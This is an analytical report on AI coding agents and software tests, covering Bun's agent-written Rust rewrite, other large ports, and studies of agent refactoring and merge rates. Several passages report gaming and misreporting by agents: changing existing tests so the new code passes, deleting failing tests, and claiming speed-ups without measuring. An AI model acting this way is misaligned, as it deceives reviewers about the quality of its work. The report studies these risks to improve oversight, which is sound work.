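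The report used Miri, a tool that runs Rust code step by step and detects undefined behaviour. This proved that the type was badly designed, but not that Bun ever used the type in the dangerous order. Like a test suite, Miri checks only the runs it is given and can't establish that code is sound, as its documentation explains. The Bun team now runs Miri on a growing part of the code.

Before the merge, the agents had searched for a related fault. Rust lets the compiler assume that nothing else will change an object while one function has exclusive use of it. In Bun, a function can call a user's JavaScript, which may change that object, and the function then keeps using an out-of-date copy. According to michaellady, the agents began with 277 suspicious places, kept 73 after review, and confirmed 23 by reading the compiled machine code. The merged version fixed 22 of them. If this account is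 right, passing tests were poor evidence about this kind of error, and the team knew it and looked for other evidence.

In the week of the merge, the team also patched 36 security flaws that an attacker could reach, according to *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026). Some may have been in the Zig code for years, since a faithful translation copies old flaws too. The team dropped three further automatic fixes. One would have introduced a new memory fault, and another didn't fix the flaw it was meant to fix.

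### Since the August release

The first stable Rust version came out on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner et al., 2026) reports more than 2,900 fixed issues and 1,517 additional tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) fixed another 202 issues, and in October *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) fixed 166. These totals include bugs of every origin, so they aren't a count of porting mistakes. But the figure of 19 is probably too low by now, because it dates from before most users had the new version.

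Some users have had trouble upgrading Bun. エンジニアノート (Engineer Notes, 2026), a Japanese blog, describes four things that broke when moving two small projects from version 1.3 to 1.4. These included the removal of a function for web servers and the rejection of a loosely written settings file that Bun used to accept. The blog points readers to Bun's official list of breaking changes, so some or all of these changes were probably deliberate. Deliberate changes can break users' code just as bugs do, but they aren't evidence that the tests missed anything.

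Piirainen complains in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the release, which Sumner had promised for 7 July, slipped repeatedly while the project built up more than 5,000 open pull requests. Translating the code took 11 days, and getting from the merge to a stable release took 14 weeks. The project also added many new features in those weeks, but the timeline still suggests that translation was the smaller part of the job.

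### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, argues against the merge in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). As he understands it, Sumner justified merging a million unreviewed lines by saying that the tests would catch any problem. Kelley objects that Bun's Zig code had passed those tests for years and was still full of bugs, so he sees no reason to trust them with the new code. Kelley had fallen out with Sumner and had long disliked Bun's code, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives.

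It depends on a slightly unfair account of Sumner's position. He never claimed that the suite would catch everything, and wrote that a change this large was bound to cause some regressions. He based the decision to merge on the tests, the two reviewing agents, the close resemblance between the old and new code, and his habit of correcting the agents' instructions instead of patching their mistakes by hand. He also distinguished merging from releasing, and in May was confident enough to commit to Rust but not to release the result to everyone.

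The old bugs are also weaker evidence than they seem. The tests missed every bug that reached users, so a list of those bugs can't show how many others the tests caught. Many on Sumner's list were memory faults that appear only when a user's code interrupts Bun at certain moments. Tests are bad at finding such faults, but Rust's compiler is good at it, at least outside `unsafe` blocks, so the rewrite added a check where the test suite was weakest.

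But Kelley is right that a gap in the test suite can hide new mistakes as well as old ones. The compiler couldn't detect that a block size was 64 when it should have been 2,048, and the tests didn't catch it either. In parts of Bun that the tests exercise poorly, only the reviewing agents and Sumner's own reading could catch a bad translation before it reached users.

The share of errors that the suite caught is hard to work out from the published figures. If each of the 972 failing files revealed a different error, and the suite missed only the 19 regressions, it caught 98% of the errors present at that stage. But a single error can make many files fail. If only 100 errors caused the 972 failures, the share falls to 84%, and if users also eventually find 100 regressions instead of 19, it falls to 50%. Mutation testing of the Zig code before the port would have given a better estimate.

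The early results favour Sumner. Claude Code moved to the Rust version in June, and he says hardly anyone noticed. Version 1.4 also fixes 128 bugs that still occur in the last Zig release. Some of that improvement came from new engineering work, a point Kelley makes about Bun's smaller size, and the bug count doesn't show how serious each bug was.

Prisma, a database company that hosts customers' programs on Bun, offers more independent evidence. Its engineers had two persistent problems with Bun 1.3. A program that repeatedly read the same stored file used more than 900 MiB of memory after about 96 reads, but on the Rust version it peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 reads. Database connections hung after Prisma paused and resumed a machine, but on the Rust version they recovered. Prisma launched a public beta on the unfinished Rust release because it passed these tests and the stable release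 failed them, and its engineers claim no more than that.

Kelley and Sumner also disagree about fuzzing. Sumner writes that the team had been fuzzing Bun's Zig version around the clock, whereas Kelley says the team told him it wasn't fuzzing anything. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different years.

### Whether the agents changed Bun's tests

Sumner's account includes the line "0 tests skipped or deleted". heise's *AI Porting*, a report from the week of the merge, mentions a complaint that some old tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. On the forum Hacker News, xiphias2 made the same complaint more bluntly.

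Sumner replied there that the merge had changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141. Most of the additions were new tests, Sumner said, and no existing test had lost an assertion. So it is true both that nobody deleted a test and that some existing tests changed.

An old test gave Bun's parser data nested 25,000 levels deep and expected an error, because the Zig version would otherwise run out of space on the stack, a kind of working memory. The Rust version needs less stack space, so it read all 25,000 levels correctly and failed the test. The team raised the number to 200,000. This looks like tampering in a list of changes, but the new behaviour was better, and the test still checks that Bun gives an error instead of crashing.

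Another commenter objected to a one-millisecond pause in a test, but others checked the history and concluded that the team was restoring a pause that had been there originally. michaellady also lists a late change titled "revert non-additive test changes", which suggests that the agents had altered some tests and the team undid those changes.

Sumner also said in the reply that the merge added five new tests that the suite skips, each for a known bug in the port that no earlier test covered. Every test that ran passed, even though the team already knew of these five bugs.

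Nobody outside the team seems to have settled the matter by reading the changes. Several people in the discussion tried, but the pull request was too big for GitHub to display. xiphias2 suggested putting the test changes in a separate pull request first. That would have let someone read the 141 deleted lines in a few minutes and settle the argument.

### GitHub's port and Anthropic's

GitHub moved the runtime behind its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust in 2026. The runtime manages the agent's sessions, tools and model calls. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents. The result was about as large as Bun's, but GitHub used a very different method.

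| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| New Rust code | about 780,000 lines | more than 800,000 lines |
| Cost of the AI | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Time to port | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| Method | everything at once | one component per pull request |
| Releases | first stable one 14 weeks after the merge | 135 during the port |

InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) explains that the old and new parts of Copilot's runtime could call each other. Each of the 128 pull requests could therefore replace one piece of a working product. A fault would usually have appeared soon after the piece that caused it, and the team could have put the old piece back. This lowers *C*, the cost of a mistake in the delegation rule, and reduces how much the tests have to cover at a time. Sumner instead chose to replace everything at once because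 he expected the temporary code joining two languages to be painful. The two projects took about the same time to reach a first stable release.

GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, since colleagues built parts of the system and reviewed the work. He adds that no human read all 800,000 lines. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, puts Toub's own time at about three weeks. By late August, GitHub (2026) was telling users that the Copilot command-line tool ran on the Rust version. The port clearly worked, but accounts of it focus much more on speed and cost than on regressions, so it's hard to tell how much the tests contributed.

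According to Engineer's Codex, rewrites suit agents because the existing program acts as a specification, but agents miss its hidden behaviour. Anthropic ran into that problem when it rewrote in Rust the Python service that customers' programs use to reach Claude. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. But customers of a live service rely on quirks that no test covers, so passing the tests wasn't enough to trust the new version. Anthropic checked the new service against the old one, and teams of agents tracked down and fixed the differences.

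This case goes against the narrow claim that the existing test suite limits what can be delegated. If it had, Anthropic would have had to stop or accept the risk, but it found a better oracle instead. The case fits very well with the broader claim that the hard part is checking code, not writing it.

### Many small migrations at Google and Spotify

Most migrations are less drastic than Bun's. A company may need to make the same small change in thousands of places, and the difficulty is finding every place and checking each change.

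*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes migrations that widened identification numbers from 32 to 64 bits. Three developers carried out 39 of these migrations in a year, with 93,574 edits in total. A language model made 69% of the edits, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as before.

Even a thorough test suite for the old program can miss the behavior that this kind of migration is meant to change. Suppose the shop widens its order numbers and the agent overlooks one function. A test that uses order 1234 will still pass, because that number fits in 32 bits. Only a number above 2,147,483,647 would expose the mistake, and nobody had a reason to put one in a test before the migration. Google's engineers also reviewed the changes before they went in, so the study measures how much typing the model saved but doesn't show how much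 code a team could safely leave unreviewed.

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes agents that make similar changes across the company's many code bases, such as moving to a new version of a library. The agent's work has to build and pass the project's tests. Then a second model compares the change with the original request. This model rejected about a quarter of the sessions, and the agent corrected itself in about half of those. Most often, the model rejected a change because the agent had done more than it was asked, for instance by tidying code unrelated to the migration.

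Tests would often accept such extra changes, because tidied code can still work. Spotify's engineers consider a wrong change that passes the tests the worst outcome, because people stop trusting the system and such errors are hard to spot across thousands of components. They had not yet measured how often the judging model was wrong.

### Public conformance suites

Some projects start with better tests than any one company would write. Web browsers have to read badly written HTML the same way, so HTML parser developers share a public suite of more than 9,000 tests. Emil Stenström used agents to write JustHTML, a Python library that passes all of them. In December 2025 Willison used Codex to translate the library into JavaScript, with the same tests as a guide, and had a working version within an evening.

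Conditions here were close to ideal. The specification is unusually precise, and other people wrote the tests, which work with any programming language. The models had probably also seen several HTML parsers in training. A team whose product has 200 tests, most of them for the login page, is unlikely to get the same result.

Software can pass every test and still have bugs. TypeScript's conformance tests gave agents a very clear target for the TypeScript checker in Bun's October release, and it passes all of them. But in the Hacker News discussion of Bun, a developer called mohsen1 wrote that his own project, tsz, also passed 100% of its tests "yet I have a ton of bugs".

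### Upgrades that lose their tests

FreshBrew (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which agents move 228 real Java projects to a newer version of Java. Afterwards, a project must build and pass its tests, and its test coverage must not fall by more than five percentage points. The coverage limit is there because an agent can get rid of a failing test by deleting it or the feature it tests. The best model in the original study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, successfully moved 52.3% of the projects to Java 17, and current models would surely do better.

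The coverage rule catches crude deletion of tests but misses some other changes. Suppose a project's tests run 800 of its 1,000 lines, or 80%. If an agent deletes a feature of 100 tested lines along with its tests, the remaining tests run 700 of 900 lines, or 78%, and the project still passes. Weakening an assertion doesn't lower coverage. Counting the tests that ran and requiring approval for edits to existing tests would catch both changes.

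FreshBrew used only projects with high test coverage, so that the tests would be good enough to reveal broken behaviour. This makes its results more trustworthy, but the benchmark can't show whether agents do worse on poorly tested projects, as the claim about tests predicts.

### The migrations nobody describes

Companies write about migrations that worked. On 5 May, nine days before the merge, Sumner told critics there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". If he had thrown the code out, few people would have counted it as a failed migration, and he might never have published the cost or the test results. Other teams have presumably attempted similar migrations, given up early and published nothing.

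FreshBrew is more useful here than any report of successes alone, because it also reports failures. Some of the smaller translation studies do too. In one, a Python port of Codex passed its unit tests but at first solved no benchmark tasks.

The successes also share more than good tests. In *The Pulse*, Gergely Orosz lists what another team would need to repeat the Bun rewrite: an extremely robust test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. Bun had all of these, plus early access to a model that few others could use. GitHub had most of them. Nobody can tell from these cases which factor mattered most.

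An experiment could give the same agent the same program to port several times, sometimes with the whole test suite and sometimes with a random half of it, and then count the regressions with tests the agent never saw. For a program a hundredth the size of Bun, each attempt would cost less than $2,000 at Bun's cost per line.

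## Evidence from refactoring and routine changes

Most agent tasks are far smaller than porting Bun, such as fixing a bug, deleting dead code or tidying a function. A busy project may accept dozens of these changes a week, which should make it easier to see whether agents do better where the tests are better.

### Ten months in dotnet/runtime

Microsoft's account of dotnet/runtime covers 878 pull requests that Copilot's agent opened between May 2025 and March 2026. Maintainers merged 535 and closed 253, and 90 were still open. Leaving out the open ones, they merged 67.9%, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's own engineers. The rate varied with the kind of task:

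| Task | Pull requests | Merged, of those decided |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and cleanup | 77 | 84.7% |
| Testing | 99 | 75.6% |
| Refactoring | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
| Features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |

The two ends of the table fit the idea that tests limit what can be delegated. Deleting dead code shouldn't change what a program does, so existing tests can check most of the result. Few tests measure speed, and the agent sometimes claimed that a change had doubled performance without measuring it, so the team taught it to use a bot that runs benchmarks. In one case, after disappointing benchmark results, the agent worked out that its approach was flawed and tried a better one.

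But Microsoft explains the order by noting that cleanup is mechanical, while performance work takes judgement. The table can't separate the two explanations. The five-point gap between refactoring and features could easily be due to chance, because the groups are so small.

The first weeks are more informative. The agent could neither compile nor test its code, because a firewall stopped it from downloading packages that the build needed and nobody had told it how to build the code. The first setup changes let it run the project's tests, which stayed the same throughout. Maintainers merged 38.1% of the pull requests from before those changes and 69% of those from after.

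However, the 38.1% comes from at most 24 pull requests, and the setup changes also gave the agent a working compiler and written instructions. The monthly rate was back to around 60% from August to October and didn't settle near 70% until November, after newer models had arrived. Microsoft concludes that "preparation matters more than the model", but both improved over the same ten months.

Microsoft also says the agent did especially well in library code with clear patterns and good test coverage. For example, maintainers merged 82.6% of its decided pull requests for the regular-expression library. Platform-specific code was harder, partly because the agent ran only on Linux and couldn't test code for Windows or macOS. These results are what we would expect if test coverage limits delegation, but Microsoft gives no coverage figures for any part of the code, and nobody varied the coverage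 to measure its effect.

### What a merge rate leaves out

The team did not fully delegate any of this work, because a maintainer requested every change and a person approved every merge. People added commits to 52% of the agent's merged pull requests, about five times the rate for human-authored pull requests. Only 30% were merged without further commits after the first human comment. The figures therefore measure the combined result of the agent's work, the tests and expert review.

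The maintainers also chose the tasks. They gave the agent well-defined work and learned to avoid the kinds it had failed at, so some of the rise in its merge rate may reflect better task selection. A closed pull request doesn't always count against the agent. Pull request 120638, for example, was useful because the reviewer closed it. Of the 253 closed pull requests, 112 expired after 30 days of inactivity, and only 41 took a wrong approach.

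A merged change can still be wrong. The team later reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%), against 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%). That is reassuring, but three reverts are too few to compare well-tested and poorly tested areas. A study would need about 3,900 pull requests in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between revert rates of 0.6% and 1.2%. Revert counts also leave out the many faults that teams fix without reverting a change. One of the agent's merged changes correctly fixed a bug in decoding Base64, a text format, when the space for the result was small, but the developer who had reported the bug then found variations of it that the agent hadn't looked for.

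Other projects' merge rates have the same weakness. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that developers merged 73.5% of 438 refactorings by agents, including some that introduced new security issues.

Microsoft's reviewers still had a lot to read despite good tests. Toub, who wrote the account, opened nine pull requests from his phone around a single flight. He estimates that each needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so a few hours of easy work for him created 5 to 9 hours of work for his colleagues. Three were still open a week later. Millions of developers depend on this code, so *C* is high enough that, under the delegation rule, changes should be read even if the tests are excellent. The project therefore can't show how much a team with good tests and less at stake could leave unread.

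Writing tests was among the kinds of work the agent did best, but Microsoft warns that it can write tests that treat a bug as the expected result. The agent also stopped early. When Toub asked it to bring one library's coverage as close to 100% as possible, coverage rose only from 71.8% to 75.1%, even after repeated prompting.

### Why refactoring should suit existing tests

Among routine tasks, refactoring should benefit most from existing tests, because a suite that passed before the change should pass afterwards without edits. A team can therefore make every test read-only and treat any failure as a warning. Agents also refactor often. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Refactoring* that agents explicitly set out to refactor in 26.1% of 14,998 commits to Java projects, and that renaming a variable was the most frequent operation.

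Developers seem to regard refactoring by agents as fairly safe. Among projects that merge some pull requests without review, 41% of agents' refactorings were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). The figure for changes to tests was 69%, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's warning about tests that record bugs as correct behavior.

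Tests help less if they depend on how the code is organised. Suppose the shop's delivery function uses a small helper, `is_large_order`, and one test calls the helper directly. If an agent folds the helper into the main function, that test fails even though every customer pays the same as before. Someone then has to change or delete the test, which the read-only rule makes harder. Microsoft tells its agent not to expose a component's internals to tests, because doing so in the past has limited what its engineers can refactor.

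Behaviour that no test checks can change silently, as the column order in the shop's sales file could. A passing suite also doesn't show that the refactoring achieved its purpose, since, as *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* points out, leaving the program unchanged preserves its behaviour. Half-finished work can pass too. When Toub asked the agent to remove two obsolete settings from dotnet/runtime, it searched only part of the code and left many uses in place until he told it to look everywhere. The leftover uses were harmless, so they didn't make any test fail.

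Speed has to be measured separately from functional correctness. In *FrontierRefactor* (2026), agents restructured code to make it faster, but 19.3% of their submissions made it slower. Across the 60 tasks, the correlation between passing the functional tests and achieving a verified speed-up was 0.04, practically zero.

### How often refactoring changes behaviour

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) measured silent changes directly. Dristi and Dwyer asked six language models to simplify or speed up small Python programs, and told them to return the code unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely. They then checked each result by differential testing on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs.

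Of the 3,538 refactorings that ran, 933 changed the program's behaviour. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Of those 933, 202 passed the programs' existing tests, so the tests caught 78% of the wrong refactorings. If every correct refactoring also passed, about 72 of every 1,000 that passed would be wrong.

Having more tests didn't help much. One set of programs came with about 21 tests each and another with 3, and in both sets the tests missed about 22% of the wrong refactorings. The programs with more tests were also more complicated, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tests, but Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the extra tests exercised the same code paths.

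The models were older, answered only once and couldn't run anything. A current agent with the same tests would make fewer mistakes and fix most of those the tests revealed. It could still deliver faults like those in the other fifth, because nothing would reveal them.

Existing tests can be much worse at catching faulty bug fixes. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce 212 small changes to eight open-source C projects, most of them bug fixes, then ran each project's tests and inspected the code by hand. GPT-4o's changes passed the tests in 124 cases, but the researchers judged only 69 of its 212 changes correct. Nine of those 69 were in a project with no test suite, so at least 64 of the 124 passing changes were wrong. Often the suite had no test for the bug. In the video library FFmpeg, all 56 changes that the researchers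 could test passed, but they judged only 10 of all the FFmpeg changes correct.

The refactoring in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* had no test oracle for the new design, but the project's large existing unit test suite offered some help and showed no regression afterwards. The developer also found no bug in about thirty further sessions, though by the 3/*n* rule this is still compatible with a fault in one session out of ten.

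### How much agent work the tests reach

In many projects the existing tests don't run the code that agents change. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, ran the test suites for 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests that agents wrote and developers merged. Tests that existed before the change ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines.

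Among Python pull requests that also changed tests, the existing tests ran 42.9% of the changed lines in refactorings, compared with 18.3% in new features. The agents' own tests raised the figure for refactoring by less than four percentage points. The worst gap was in error handling, where tests missed more than 80% of the new lines in error-catching blocks in both languages.

Developers merged all this code anyway. They may have read it carefully, the stakes may have been low, or they may have unknowingly taken risks. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found similar merge rates for agents' pull requests with and without tests. If tests limit what teams can safely accept, many teams are exceeding that limit, and merge rates are a poor way to detect it.

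### Experiments that change which tests an agent has

No paper seems to have measured how agents' performance varies with a project's test coverage or mutation score. The closest evidence comes from a few experiments that change which tests the agent can see.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, took sequences of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. In one comparison, agents attempted the same requests in two versions of each project, one with and one without the developers' tests for the features that earlier requests had added. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 succeeded 4 to 5 percentage points more often with the tests present.

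Those tests removed more than half of the failures, since the two models succeeded on about 93% to 95% of requests without them. If reading a change cost $200, a team could justify leaving it unread when a mistake would cost up to about $3,300 at a 6% chance of an undetected mistake, or up to $10,000 at a 2% chance. The gain may also have other causes, because the tests revealed names and conventions that the next request assumed, and the researchers used some of the same tests for grading. Most of the projects were small.

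Checks mattered more when agents built on their own work. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed an average of 51% of the 20-request sequences when nobody told them about their mistakes. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. When the researchers told the agents "verification failed" after each failed request and allowed one repair, the average rose to 59%. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake, so teams that rely on them to fill gaps in coverage get little protection.

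Which existing tests an agent is given also affects its results. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) reports that giving two agents a small set of relevant existing tests raised the rate at which they resolved issues by 8.0% to 9.4% and made them cheaper to run. But agents don't always use the tests they have. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), researchers gave agents reports of bugs that developers had already fixed. The agents often edited the code anyway, even when the project contained a test that would have shown the bug was fixed.

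### A direct test of the claim

Comparing well-tested projects with poorly tested ones wouldn't settle whether test coverage limits delegation. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that projects differ in how much they use agents, and that pooling them can hide a real difference or reverse it. In the C projects, GPT-4o succeeded on 55% to 60% of the changes to three small libraries and on about 13% of those to FFmpeg, where the tests caught none of its errors. Chong and colleagues attribute much of this gap to file size. The gap isn't evidence that weak tests hold agents back, because the model was given no test results.

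A better study would extend the experiment suggested for migrations to routine requests, using several copies of one project:

| What the agent gets | What the result would reveal |
|---|---|
| The full test suite | The baseline |
| A random half of the tests | Whether fewer tests lead to more mistakes |
| All the tests, with half of the assertions removed | Whether checking matters when coverage stays the same |
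| Half of the tests, plus new ones by a separate agent | Whether agents can supply what is missing |
| Half of the tests, plus notes by someone who knows the project | Whether human knowledge can make up for missing tests |

Hidden tests would again count the regressions, and maintainers would decide whether to merge each change without knowing which copy it came from. If judgement matters most, the notes should help more than the new tests, and the maintainers should still reject many changes made with the full suite.

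The study would need about 750 requests for each copy to have a good chance of detecting a fall in wrong changes from 6% to 3%. Cuadron and Gupta have already published 5,600 requests, each with hidden tests.
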